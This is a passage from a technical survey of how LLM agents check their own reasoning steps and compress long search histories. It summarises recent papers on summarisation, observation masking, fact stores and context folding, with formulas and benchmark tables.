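In theory, even a weak checker can help. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analyse a model that solves a problem step by step. It checks each step, discards the step if the check reports an error, and tries again. Let μ be the chance that a proposed step is right, e₊ the chance that the checker accepts a wrong step, and e₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. Their theorem states that checking does at least as well as not checking if and only if

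e₊ + e₋ ≤ 1.

The reason is visible in a single step. The checker accepts a right step with probability μ(1 − e₋) and a wrong one with probability (1 − μ)e₊. The model keeps trying until the checker accepts something, so the chance that the accepted step is right is

μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊].

This is higher than μ whenever the checker accepts right steps at a higher rate than wrong ones (1 − e₋ > e₊). If μ is 0.6, e₊ is 0.4 and e₋ is 0.1, the chance that a step is right rises from 60% to 77%. For a problem with three such steps, the chance of getting all of them right rises from 22% to 46%.

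The ten terminal agents' checks easily meet this condition. They passed about 39% of wrong drafts and failed to pass about 10% of right ones, for a sum of about 0.49. But the review in the opening example has a sum of 0.5, and it did not improve the accuracy of the agent with 90 right drafts. Under the theorem's assumptions, that agent would have reached 95%.

The theorem and the example differ in what happens after the checker rejects a draft. The theorem assumes unlimited retries, each as likely to succeed as the first attempt. In the example, the agent made one repair, which worked only half the time. In practice, an agent that has failed once is also less likely to succeed on the next attempt, because the question is probably hard for it. Yu and colleagues extend the theorem by letting each rejection lower the chance that the next attempt is right. For checking to help under that assumption,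 the checker must reject fewer correct steps than in the original theorem.

The experiments used models of 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. These tasks fit the theory well because each step can be labelled right or wrong and the model can retry a rejected step. Checking generally improved accuracy, but it hurt or failed to help some of the smallest models, which rejected too many correct steps. Retries were limited, so the experiments didn't fully meet the theorem's assumptions. They also didn't involve natural language or searching.

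Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on problems like those in training but didn't make the checker better overall. After training, the checker rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones. This trade-off makes sense when retries are limited, because each false rejection uses one up. The same shift could be dangerous in a fact-checking agent, which would finish more often but let more false claims through.

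### Finding the first mistake

A checker may also need to identify where the reasoning went wrong. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyse a model that retries a problem while keeping its failed attempts in context. After each failure, a reflection marks one step as wrong, and the model becomes less likely to take that step again.

If a solution has n steps and each is right with probability p, one independent attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.7 and n = 20, that is about 0.08%, or one success in roughly 1,250 attempts. The theory shows that reflection can make the number of attempts needed grow polynomially with n instead of exponentially. But it must identify the earliest wrong step often enough, because ruling out that step also rules out everything that could follow from it.

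Reflection that finds only late mistakes can be almost useless. Suppose each attempt has 20 steps, and reflection marks mistakes only in the second half until it has ruled out every wrong step there. Under the theory's assumptions, the chance of choosing the right first step then stays the same for the first 1,023 attempts. In the mayor of Cambridge example, rejecting one English council record after another would help little while the agent still assumed Cambridge was in England.

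If the reflection wrongly endorses a bad step, the model becomes more likely to repeat it and less likely to solve the problem. In this model, ruling out bad steps is safer than reinforcing steps that merely look good.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The model must always have some chance of producing the right next step, must respond to each reflection by avoiding the marked step, and must never resume from a point it has already ruled out. The model must also be able to tell when an attempt has failed, which a search agent often can't do because a wrong answer may look well supported.

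The experiments support only parts of the theory. When Wolf and colleagues inserted one error into arithmetic and equation-solving examples, a 4-billion-parameter model often found the first wrong step but sometimes marked a later one. On competition maths, most self-corrections by a 1.5-billion-parameter model changed its chance of success only slightly, while a few raised it a lot and others lowered it. Many runs failed because the models returned to steps they had already ruled out. LoongReflect's form of backtracking, which hides abandoned branches from the model, could make such loops less likely.

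## Fitting the search history into a short context window

LoongReflect hides old text so that the model won't return to it, but most harnesses do so because the full history no longer fits in the context window. The harness then has to choose what the model sees in its next round, and the function g in Vₜ = g(Hₜ) represents that choice.

### What fills the window

Search results take up most of a search agent's history. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration*, ran two agents on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and examined the last request to the model in each run, leaving out the question and the instructions. Document text made up 85.0% of it for an agent with a keyword search engine and 62.3% for one that explored the collection with terminal commands. Text from outside the benchmark's annotated evidence made up 74.4% and 52.0%. Some of that text was probably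 useful, since a page outside the annotated evidence can still supply a name for the next query or rule out a candidate.

The usual update rule is to append each round until the text exceeds a budget L, and then compress:

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ ∘ (τₜ, aₜ, oₜ) if the result fits within L, and

Vₜ = (q, C(Vₜ₋₁ ∘ (τₜ, aₜ, oₜ))) otherwise.

The symbol ∘ means "followed by", and C is the compressor.

Suppose the window holds 32,000 tokens, the instructions and question take up 2,000, and each round adds 3,000. The window is full after ten rounds, because 2,000 + 10 × 3,000 = 32,000. If the harness replaces those rounds with a 2,000-token summary, 28,000 tokens are free, which is enough for nine more rounds. It then compacts after rounds 10, 19, 28, 37, 46 and 55, six times in a 60-round run. A real harness would compact slightly earlier, since the model needs room to write.

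Compaction also saves money, even when the window is large enough to hold everything. The model rereads the visible context on each call, so in this example it would read about 5.4 million tokens over 60 rounds without compaction and about 1.1 million with it, including what it reads to write the summaries. The saving in cost is smaller with some providers, because they charge as little as a tenth of the usual price for text they processed in an earlier call (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025, *The Complexity Trap*). With that discount on everything except the summarising calls, the saving falls from about 80% to about 40%.

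The main methods differ in what they leave in view:

| Method | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest text | The latest rounds in full | All earlier thoughts, actions and results |
| Observation masking | All thoughts and actions, and the latest results | Older results |
| Running summary | A summary rewritten every round | Anything the latest version omits |
| Periodic summary | The last summary and all rounds since | Details the summary omits |
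| Append-only notes | Every note and the current page | Earlier pages, thoughts and actions |
| Fact store | Extracted facts and the latest result | Earlier thoughts, actions and results |
| Folding | Summaries of finished sub-tasks and the current work | The steps within those sub-tasks |
| Files | References to stored text | Nothing permanently, but the agent has to ask for the text |

### Dropping or masking old text

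Dropping the oldest text requires no extra model calls, but an old step can matter more than a recent one. In AppWorld, for example, an agent may need an access token it received at login many steps earlier. Lia and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning What Not to Forget*, train a tiny scorer to find such steps. It estimates each old step's importance from ten simple features. The harness then keeps the verbatim text of the steps with the highest score per token, up to 2,048 tokens, and always keeps the last five steps. The training labels come from past runs, where a step counts as important if at least three later steps reuse an identifier it introduced.

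With GPT-4.1-mini, the agent completed 44.0% of tasks with its full history, 41.1% with the scorer and 34.5% when the harness dropped the oldest steps. But on the hardest tasks, the scorer did slightly worse than dropping the oldest steps (14.3% against 17.5%), and both were far below the full history (31.7%). The labels may also suit search less well. An agent might need a date of birth only once, in its final answer, and a rule that counts reuse would mark the step that found it as unimportant.

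Observation masking removes only old tool results. If M is the number of recent results to keep, the model at turn t sees

oᵢ′ = a placeholder if i < t − M, and oᵢ otherwise.

The placeholder might read "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." Masking slows the growth of the context but doesn't stop it. If 85% of each 3,000-token round is search results, a masked round still takes up 450 tokens plus the placeholder. With M = 5, the 32,000-token window in the example would fill after about 38 rounds, compared with ten without masking.

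Lindenbauer and colleagues compared masking with summaries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for coding agents to fix. Masking kept the last ten results. The summary method condensed 21 turns at a time and left the last ten unchanged. The table shows the share of issues solved, with the average cost per issue in parentheses:

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
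| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% ($1.12) | 15.0% ($0.55) | 16.0% ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0% ($0.51) | 24.6% ($0.46) | 24.8% ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% ($1.29) | 54.8% ($0.61) | 53.8% ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% ($0.41) | 35.6% ($0.18) | 36.0% ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4% ($0.56) | 36.4% ($0.24) | 31.4% ($0.25) |

Masking was the cheapest option for four of the five models, and in those tests the agent solved at most one percentage point more issues with summaries than with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that context management cuts costs without significantly reducing performance, but in the last row, the agent solved significantly fewer issues with either method than with the full history.

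Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7.2% of the cost. Runs with summaries also tended to last longer. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they averaged 52 turns, compared with 44 for runs with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary obscures signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. The cheapest approach they tried was a hybrid that masks old results first and summarises only when a run gets very long. In a test on 50 issues, it cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone.

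The cost results probably carry over to search, since tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average coding turn, close to Kim and colleagues' figure for the agent with a search engine. The accuracy results are less certain to carry over, because a coding agent can reopen a file to see its current state, while a search agent may need a sentence from round two as evidence for its final answer. Masking removes that sentence unless the agent quoted it in a thought, and in the earlier example of Anna Lind's birthplace the agent had ignored it. The number of results to keep also needs tuning. In OpenHands, a different coding harness, keeping ten results worked badly, while keeping 58 worked as well as the summaries.

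### Running and periodic summaries

In a running summary such as MemAgent's, a fact has to survive every rewrite. *AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk with an assumed 1% chance of losing a given detail each time. After 100 rewrites, the detail survives with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With six periodic summaries and the same loss rate, it would survive 94% of the time. That second figure is probably too high, because each periodic summary condenses nine or ten rounds at once and is likely to lose more than a small rewrite would.

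*ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent search normally until it approaches the context limit. Each time it does, a separate model summarizes the evidence, the remaining gaps and possible next steps, and the agent restarts with only the question and that summary.

They tested this on existing agents with 32,000-token windows. The results for a 30-billion-parameter agent are below. GAIA is a set of general research tasks, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp.

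| Method | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, stopping at the limit | 45.0% | 23.9% | 12.8% |
| Latest 22,000 tokens | 40.1% | 24.1% | 10.3% |
| MEM1, a running summary | 33.3% | 25.0% | 12.7% |
| ReSum, ordinary 30B summariser | 45.6% | 24.8% | 12.2% |
| ReSum, 30B summariser trained for the job | 47.3% | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ReSum, 120B summariser | 51.5% | 27.3% | 18.8% |

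The quality of the summariser matters a lot. With an ordinary 30B model writing the summaries, the agent did about as well as one that stopped when its context window was full. The trained summariser learned from more than 9,000 examples written by the 120B model. Because these summaries also suggest next steps, part of the gain may come from a better model's advice rather than from better memory. A useful control would let the 120B model give the same advice to an agent that keeps its full history.

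### Notes that the agent can't delete

With a running summary, the model decides in every round both what to add and what to keep. Savadikar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMBER*, leave only the first decision to the model. After choosing an action, the agent writes a note mₜ, and the harness adds it to the list of earlier notes:

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∥ [mₜ].

At the next step, the model sees the task, the current page and every note so far. It can't edit or remove notes. This protects facts from later rewrites, but mistaken notes also stay, and the model can correct them only by adding new ones.

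The tests used WebArena Lite, where agents carry out tasks on copies of real kinds of websites, such as an online shop and a forum. These are the average success rates after training:

| Memory | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Past thoughts and actions | 28.4% | 44.6% |
| Memory rewritten at every step | 32.8% | 46.8% |
| Append-only notes | 36.9% | 48.8% |

With the larger model, the two-point lead over rewriting is within the variation between runs. Savadikar and colleagues also showed that the 9B model reached 35.6% with a rewritten memory after first learning from more carefully prepared examples. Rewriting can therefore work nearly as well, but it is harder to learn from a reward that depends only on whether the task succeeded.

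Append-only notes also grow until they fill the window. By step 30, when the tests ended, the prompt averaged 7,400 tokens with these notes, 4,000 with the rewritten memory and 90,000 with the full history. An agent that runs for hundreds of rounds would eventually have to compress its notes.

### Storing facts

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which breaks search results into facts such as (Richard Grant, from, Harlem). The agent can search, add facts to its store ("assert") or answer. In each round, its prompt contains the question, the store and the latest search result. By the eighth turn, this prompt was about a quarter as long as that of an agent that kept everything.

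Training rewards the agent for finding facts that tend to accompany right answers. The agent makes six attempts at each question, and the harness groups facts that mean the same thing. If a fact appears in N attempts, of which S end correctly, its estimated success rate is

P = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1).

The added constants prevent an estimate of 0 or 1 for a fact that appears only once. The fact's value is P minus the share of all six attempts that were right. Suppose three of the six attempts are right and a fact appears in exactly those three. Then P = 3.5/4 = 0.875, and the fact's value is 0.875 − 0.5 = 0.375. Adding valuable facts to the store earns a reward, and 20% of it goes to the search that found them. The method measures correlation, so it can reward a fact that often accompanies the right answer but isn't needed for it.

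With a 7-billion-parameter model, FactAgent averaged 51.2% exact match over seven question sets, compared with 43.2% for Search-R1 and 48.0% for ReSearch. The store kept the prompt short, but the gain in accuracy depended on training with rewards for facts. Without those rewards, FactAgent scored only 40.5%.

### Is a fact store a sufficient statistic?

The FactAgent paper also makes a theoretical claim, that the store is a sufficient statistic of the history. This means that someone who knows the store could not make better predictions by seeing the full history as well. If Φ(Hₜ) stands for the question, the latest result and the store, the condition is

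P(oₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, a) = P(oₜ₊₁ | Φ(Hₜ), a),

and the same must hold for the final reward.

According to the main text, the paper formally proves that the store is sufficient, but the appendix introduces this as an assumption. From that assumption, it proves that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and that the best possible agent with the store does as well as the best possible agent with the full history. The proof gives no reason to think that the store is sufficient.

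Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give a short argument that points the other way. A compressor C that loses information can turn two different histories into the same text:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂.

If two different search histories compress to the same text, a model that sees only that text cannot reliably answer a later question that depends on how they differ.

The Anna Lind example shows how this could happen with a fact store. Suppose the agent reads in one history that she was born in Turku, and reads in another that she was born in Tampere. In both, it considers her irrelevant and stores nothing. Several rounds later, it learns that she designed the library in the question. The two stores are now identical, but the right answers differ, so the store is not sufficient.

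This argument doesn't show that fact stores usually fail, because a store can omit almost everything and still be sufficient for a particular question. For the Lost Gravity question, it needs only the manufacturer and the manufacturer's country. But the agent has to choose what to store before it knows what will matter, so it can't guarantee that the store will be sufficient.

A search agent can also often recover information it has lost. Once it knows that Lind designed the library, it can search for her birthplace again, which takes one more round. The loss is more serious if the page was hard to find or has since changed, or if the agent doesn't realise that anything is missing. Researchers could measure how often the assumption holds by having the same model answer once from the store and once from the full history of the same run.

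### Folding finished sub-tasks

A summary triggered by a full window can interrupt the agent in the middle of a line of inquiry. Folding instead compresses the history after the agent finishes a sub-task. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the agent uses the command "branch" to start a sub-task, such as checking one candidate, and "return" to end it with a short report. The harness then removes all the steps in between from the visible context and keeps the report.

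To teach the agent to use these commands well, training adds three penalties to the usual reward for a right answer. The first applies when the main thread fills more than half of the window, which encourages the agent to do its reading in branches. The second applies when another model judges that a branch has strayed from its assigned sub-task. The third applies when a tool call fails.

These are the results on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a 36-billion-parameter model:

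| Agent | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the extra penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, 32,000-token window | 28.6% | 44.6% | – |
| Full history, 327,000-token window | 47.8% | 54.0% | – |
| Periodic summaries, 32,000-token window | 38.6% | 52.7% | – |
| Folding, 32,000-token window | 42.0% | 56.7% | 62.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that folding significantly outperforms summaries, but with the same training its lead is four percentage points, or six questions. The rest of the lead comes from the extra penalties. Before training, the agent that kept its full history in a large window did best.

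AgentFold lets the agent fold, or condense, its history at every step and choose how much to fold. If the latest step turned up something useful, the agent can give that step its own summary. If steps 6 to 16 led nowhere, it can replace all eleven with one sentence recording the dead end. An important detail can therefore stay in its own summary without being rewritten repeatedly. After 100 turns, the context averaged about 7,000 tokens, 92% less than with the full history.

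AgentFold, which has 30 billion parameters, scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0%. It is unclear how much folding contributed, because Ye and colleagues didn't train the same model on the same questions with another way of managing context. Tongyi-DeepResearch, which is the same size as AgentFold, scored 42.2% in Wu and colleagues' tests with a 128,000-token window and no folding, but it was trained differently.

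### Keeping the text outside the window

A harness can also store the full text outside the context window and let the agent fetch parts of it. Unlike ReMemR1's callbacks, this keeps details that the agent never wrote down, but the agent must still recognise that it needs them.

IndexAct, a system by Kim and colleagues, keeps document text out of the context window until the agent requests it. A search returns a reference to a set of documents and the number of documents in it. The agent can narrow the set, combine it with another or return to an earlier one without reading any documents. To get evidence, it requests the text around a particular word or phrase. On BrowseComp-Plus, IndexAct found more of the needed evidence than agents with terminal commands did, and used less context on average.

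KVMEM reduces the computation needed to reread text by saving the internal values that the model computed when it first read the text, and loading the relevant blocks back later. On a set of long coding tasks, KVMEM raised the success rate from 43.8% with compaction alone to 48.4%. It requires access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with commercial models accessed through an API.

### Training agents to work from summaries

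An agent trained on complete histories may reason poorly when it suddenly gets a question and a summary instead. Wu and colleagues therefore train agents with ReSum switched on. Each summary splits a run into segments, and a run with K summaries has K + 1 of them. Only the final answer earns a reward, R, which is 1 or 0. The method compares several runs on the same question and gives every segment of a run the same score:

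A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R.

If one run in four is correct, the correct run scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong run scores −0.58. If the correct run has two summaries, all three of its segments get 1.73, so an early search can get credit for an answer that came two summaries later. A useless segment in a correct run gets the same credit, so the method needs many runs to distinguish useful segments from useless ones.

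Training with ReSum on 1,000 questions raised the 30B agent's score on BrowseComp-ZH from 24.1% to 33.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used complete histories in training and ReSum only in the test, gave 29.3%. On GAIA, both kinds of training gave 48.5%. MEM1 also improved a lot once the agent had trained with it. It scored 19.5% on BrowseComp, slightly more than ReSum's 18.3%, but used nearly three times as many tokens.

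In ReSum, a separate model writes the summaries and stays fixed while the agent trains. Training is less stable when the agent writes its own summaries. In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) explain that each summary determines what the agent sees next, so changing how the agent summarises also changes the inputs it learns from. They compute separate training signals for summaries and ordinary actions, and add a term that discourages the agent from behaving differently with a summary than with the full context. They also train on only some segments of each run, and report that training is 5.19 times as fast.

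### Improving the compression prompt

Operators of commercial models usually can't retrain them, but they can change the prompt that asks for a summary. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ACON*, automate this:

1. The agent attempts each training task twice, once with its full history and once with compression.
2. The harness collects the tasks that succeeded with the full history and failed with compression.
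3. A language model compares the two versions of the context and describes what the compressed one lacked.
4. The model uses these descriptions to write several new prompts, and the harness keeps the one that works best on the same tasks.
5. In a second pass, the model looks at successful compressed runs, identifies what the agent actually used, and shortens the prompt's requirements accordingly.

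Compression does not cause every failure in step 2. If an agent succeeds on half its attempts by chance, a quarter of the tasks will show this pattern even when compression does no harm. Running each task several times would make the comparison more reliable but also more expensive.

Across three sets of tasks, ACON reduced the longest prompts by 26% to 54% and had higher success rates than other compression methods. Kang and colleagues also trained smaller models to imitate the compressor, and these kept over 95% of its accuracy. In Lia and Mazumder's AppWorld test, an agent using a version of ACON without the repeated improvement of the prompt completed 26.2% of tasks, compared with 34.5% when the oldest steps were dropped instead. Lia and Mazumder attribute the lower rate partly to summaries that lost exact identifiers.

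### Compaction in current products

Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code mostly rely on periodic summaries. According to Chai and colleagues, the harness prompts a model to write a handoff note covering progress, decisions, constraints and next steps, from which the agent continues. OpenHands and OpenClaw use a separate component to condense or prune the history. The products differ in when they compact the history and how much recent text they leave unchanged.

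For search, Wu and colleagues' tests with Tongyi-DeepResearch give an idea of what a developer could gain. Several of them work at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, which built the agent. These are its BrowseComp scores:

| Window (tokens) | Tool calls allowed | Full history | ReSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

Summaries helped most when the context window was small. An agent with a 64,000-token window and its full history did slightly better than one with a 32,000-token window and summaries, although the first agent could also make twice as many tool calls. A developer who can use a larger window may therefore gain more from doing so than from summarizing the history.

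The harness must also make clear to the model what a summary is. A summary often lists unfinished work, and the model may mistake an old item for a new request. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the notice that the Hermes harness places before every summary to prevent this. The notice instructs the model to "treat it as background reference, NOT as active instructions" and to avoid repeating work described in it. If the latest user message conflicts with the summary, the model should follow the message and drop the outdated items.

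## What summaries lose and how agents behave afterwards

Each compaction is another chance to lose a fact. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given fact and the losses are independent, the fact has a 0.9⁶, or about 53%, chance of surviving all six compactions in the earlier 60-round example.

Some facts are easier to keep than others. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) points out that summaries lose exact values and exceptions first. A summary might keep the finding that a drug works against a family of enzymes but drop the measurements for each enzyme. Suppose half the facts have a 99% chance of surviving each compaction and the other half have an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but after six compactions, on average 94% of the easy facts remain and only 28% of the hard ones. Search questions often ask for a date or a number, so their answers are probably hard to keep.

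Errors can also compound. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) argues that a mistake in one summary affects what the agent retrieves next, and so what goes into the following summary. It therefore predicts that errors grow faster than the number of compactions.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracked three rules through up to 30 compactions in programming runs. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If every compaction had removed the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did, the tenth summary would have left out 2.92. The actual loss may have been slower because some rules were much more likely to be lost than others, or because some models' summaries were much more likely to lose them.

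After a compaction, OpenAI's Codex shows users a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate" (quoted in *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

### What a single compaction costs

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage from one compaction on 200 tasks: 79 BrowseComp questions, 96 software issues and 25 workplace tasks involving files and tools. An agent with its full history had solved each task in all three attempts. The researchers took one successful run per task, stopped it a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and had another model summarize the history in about 10% of its original length. The agent then continued from the same point with only the original task and the summary. It could take only as many further actions as the original run had taken.

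The agent finished an average of 56.7% of the tasks across twelve summarising models. It finished 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve, and 46.0% with summaries by the worst. Its success rate averaged 74% on the software issues, 43% on the search questions and 32% on the workplace tasks.

The limit on actions probably makes compaction look more harmful than it is. Runs vary in length even when the agent has its full history, and a continuation that needed one more action than the original run counted as a failure. Over 90% of the failed continuations ran out of actions. A useful control would let the agent continue with its full history under the same limit. The comparison between summarisers doesn't have this problem, and the 22.5-point gap shows that summary quality matters a lot.

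These losses are compatible with ReSum's gains on BrowseComp. In those tests, the agent would have had to stop when its context window filled up if it hadn't summarized, whereas here the full history still fitted.

### Why search and coding respond differently

Success on the search tasks fell as compaction came later, from 52.9% when the researchers stopped the run a quarter of the way through to 34.6% at three quarters. On the software issues, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The history to summarise grew in both cases, so its length alone can't explain the difference.

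A coding agent stores part of its progress in the files it edits. In the software runs, the agent had edited a file before the compaction in 30% of the early cases and 88% of the late ones. A search agent stores nothing on the web, so its candidates, rejected leads and evidence exist only in its history.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by withholding the summary as well as the history:

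| What the agent started from | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, question only | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Search, with summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Coding, original files, no summary | 48.5% | 35.5% | 15.6% |
| Coding, edited files, no summary | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |
| Coding, edited files, with summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |

At the latest point, the edited files alone raised success on the software issues from 15.6% to 71.9%, and the summary added another 14 percentage points.

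In search, the summary added 26 or 27 points at every stage, so late summaries were about as useful as early ones. Success fell at later stages by about the same amount with or without a summary, which suggests that the agent did worse mainly because it had fewer actions left to redo lost work. Among questions interrupted at the same stage, those with more actions left did not have significantly higher success rates. But a question that takes many actions is probably also harder, which could hide the benefit of a larger budget.

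A summary can lose any work that the agent has not written to a file. In one software task, the agent had found the cause of a bug and a function that could help fix it, but had not yet edited anything. Eight of the twelve summaries named the function, and the agent succeeded with four of those. It failed with all four summaries that left the function out. In one of those failed runs, the agent used four of its eight remaining actions to find the function again.

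### When a guess becomes a fact

A summary can keep a finding but change how certain it looks. One BrowseComp question asks for the girls' school that merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before its history was compacted, the agent had found Emmanuel College in Australia, which opened in 1991 after St Ann's College merged with a boys' school. But "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, not Latin. In the original run, the agent kept searching and eventually found Veritas College in South Africa, where the girls' school in the merger was the Convent of Our Lady of Mercy.

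One model's summary listed Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified". The agent ran one more check and answered St Ann's. Other summaries included the detail that the name was Hebrew, but the agent usually moved on to another near-match and stopped there. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and both kept other candidates open. In one of these two cases, the agent succeeded by finding a web page that reproduced the benchmark question.

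A stopping rule that uses only the summary would probably miss this kind of error, because the conflicting evidence may no longer be in the context. A coverage check like HALT's could still detect it if the harness had kept the retrieved sentences.

The opposite error is to reopen a question the agent had already settled. In another run, the agent had rejected an article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries included the mismatch. Four either recorded a rejection or just listed the mismatch, and the agent found the right article with each of them. The other eight suggested that the article might still fit, for example if one author didn't count. The agent used up all 39 remaining actions without finishing when it was given five of those eight. Counting only how many facts each summary kept would not have revealed this difference.

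To see how common these errors were, Chen and colleagues had a model compare the histories, summaries and continuations of failed runs, and checked a sample of its labels by hand. A guess presented as settled appeared in 56.7% of the failures that ended early and in 46.0% of those that ran out of actions. The difference is modest, and early endings made up only about 8% of the failures in search. Repeating completed work was much more common. It happened in 54.8% of the failed runs where it was possible, and the rate was 18 percentage points higher when the summary lacked an important fact.

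Summarising can also help, because it makes a model reread the whole history. One agent spent 145 rounds looking for a critic whom an academic had called a gift to the world. An obituary of the novelist Chinua Achebe containing that phrase appeared in its results in round three, and the article it needed appeared in round 22, but the agent opened neither. GPT-5.6-Sol connected the two in its summary and marked the answer as unconfirmed. The agent then checked the answer and finished in three actions, compared with 49 in the original run.

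### Repeated work and missed endings

An agent that forgets what it has done can look as if it is searching too much. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents to work in a terminal, describes a training run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because the requested length didn't fit the context budget. The harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents repeated completed work and took 30 turns on average, up from 22. Penalising agents for taking many turns, as some methods do to reduce over-search, would not have restored the missing history.

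*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* studied these effects in AppWorld, where an agent can usually look up lost information again. MiniMax-M3 both did the tasks and wrote the summaries. On 147 tasks, dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising it, or slightly better, when the context budget was 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the agent completed 72.8% of the tasks with summaries and 42.2% with the oldest text dropped. Both methods did worse than keeping the full history at every budget.

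The near-tie at moderate budgets doesn't seem to be a general rule. The researchers also ran 168 other tasks twice each, with a budget of about 4,000 tokens and a second model, Kimi-K2.7-Code:

| Context | MiniMax-M3, average | Solved in both runs | Solved at least once | Kimi, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 77.4% | 94.0% | 82.7% |
| Oldest text dropped | 63.7% | 53.0% | 74.4% | 58.3% |
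| Summaries | 71.4% | 59.5% | 83.3% | 46.1% |

Summaries beat dropping old text by about eight points with MiniMax-M3 and lost by twelve with Kimi.

The two middle columns show that compaction also made the results less consistent. MiniMax-M3 solved 16.6% of the tasks in one run but not the other when it kept its full history, and 23.8% when it used summaries. An operator who tests a summariser with one run per task could easily miss this.

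One cause may be that the agent has trouble recognising when it has finished. The researchers took the last decision point of each run that had gone through a compaction, gave the model three versions of the history up to that point, and sampled ten next actions for each version. With a 2,000-token budget, the model ended the task in 44.6% of the samples when given the summary, 77.2% when given the history with the oldest text dropped, and 66.6% when given the full history. With the summary, it more often kept acting or added content that the task didn't require.

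Dropping old text leaves the latest actions and results unchanged, so the agent can see that it has just completed the last step. A summary may contain the same information, but within a longer account of progress and plans. This would explain why an agent with less information was better at stopping. But the test covers only the final decision, and an agent that has lost its early history may never reach it.

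Another experiment measured how much the latest actions and results influence what the model does next. The researchers compared the model's distribution of next actions under different contexts with its distribution under the full history, using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The distance was 0.149 when an older summary was followed by the recent steps in full, 0.233 when a new summary covered those steps, and 0.289 when the recent steps were left out. By this measure, summarising the recent steps preserved about 40% of their effect.

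### Testing a summary by what the agent does next

Whether a run succeeds is a poor measure of a single summary, and this problem affects ACON. The agent may recover from a bad summary or fail for unrelated reasons.

*Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* instead tests each compaction where it happens. The harness restores the same state of the apps and lets the agent continue several times from the context before compaction and several times from the context after it. It then counts how many of the next few actions either produce an error or repeat an earlier call. If G is that count, the score for a summary s is

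Q(s) = −(average G with summary s − average G before compaction).

Suppose the agent makes 0.6 such actions on average without compaction, 1.0 with summary A and 0.7 with summary B. A scores 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 and B scores 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so B is better. Comparing each count with the one without compaction excludes mistakes that the agent would have made anyway.

In 4,640 continuations from 590 compactions, the first action after a compaction was more likely to fail, with about one extra error for every nine compactions. Repeated calls were only slightly more common at first but increased from the second action on. The agent may first act on a detail it has lost or misremembered, get an error, and then look the detail up again.

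The researchers used these scores to improve the summarising prompt. For each of twelve compactions, they generated three summaries and gave another model the best and worst. That model wrote five new prompts. The researchers tested these on a separate set of tasks and chose the prompt with which the agent most often solved a task twice in a row. Their method, TRACE, is unrelated to the system for historians of the same name.

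On the 168 tasks, the new prompt raised MiniMax-M3's average success from 71.4% to 77.1%, and the share solved in both runs from 59.5% to 67.3%. With Kimi, average success rose from 46.1% to 84.5%, slightly above the 82.7% with the full history. Such a large jump suggests that the original prompt suited Kimi badly. Part of the gain may also come from choosing the best of five prompts, or from letting the model that wrote them read the agent's instructions. A comparison with the best of five prompts written without the paired tests would show how much the tests contributed.

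A search agent could use the same test, but repeated and failed actions wouldn't reveal every problem. The agent that answered St Ann's needed only two actions, and it could reach that wrong answer without either one failing or repeating an earlier call.

### Entries with no source

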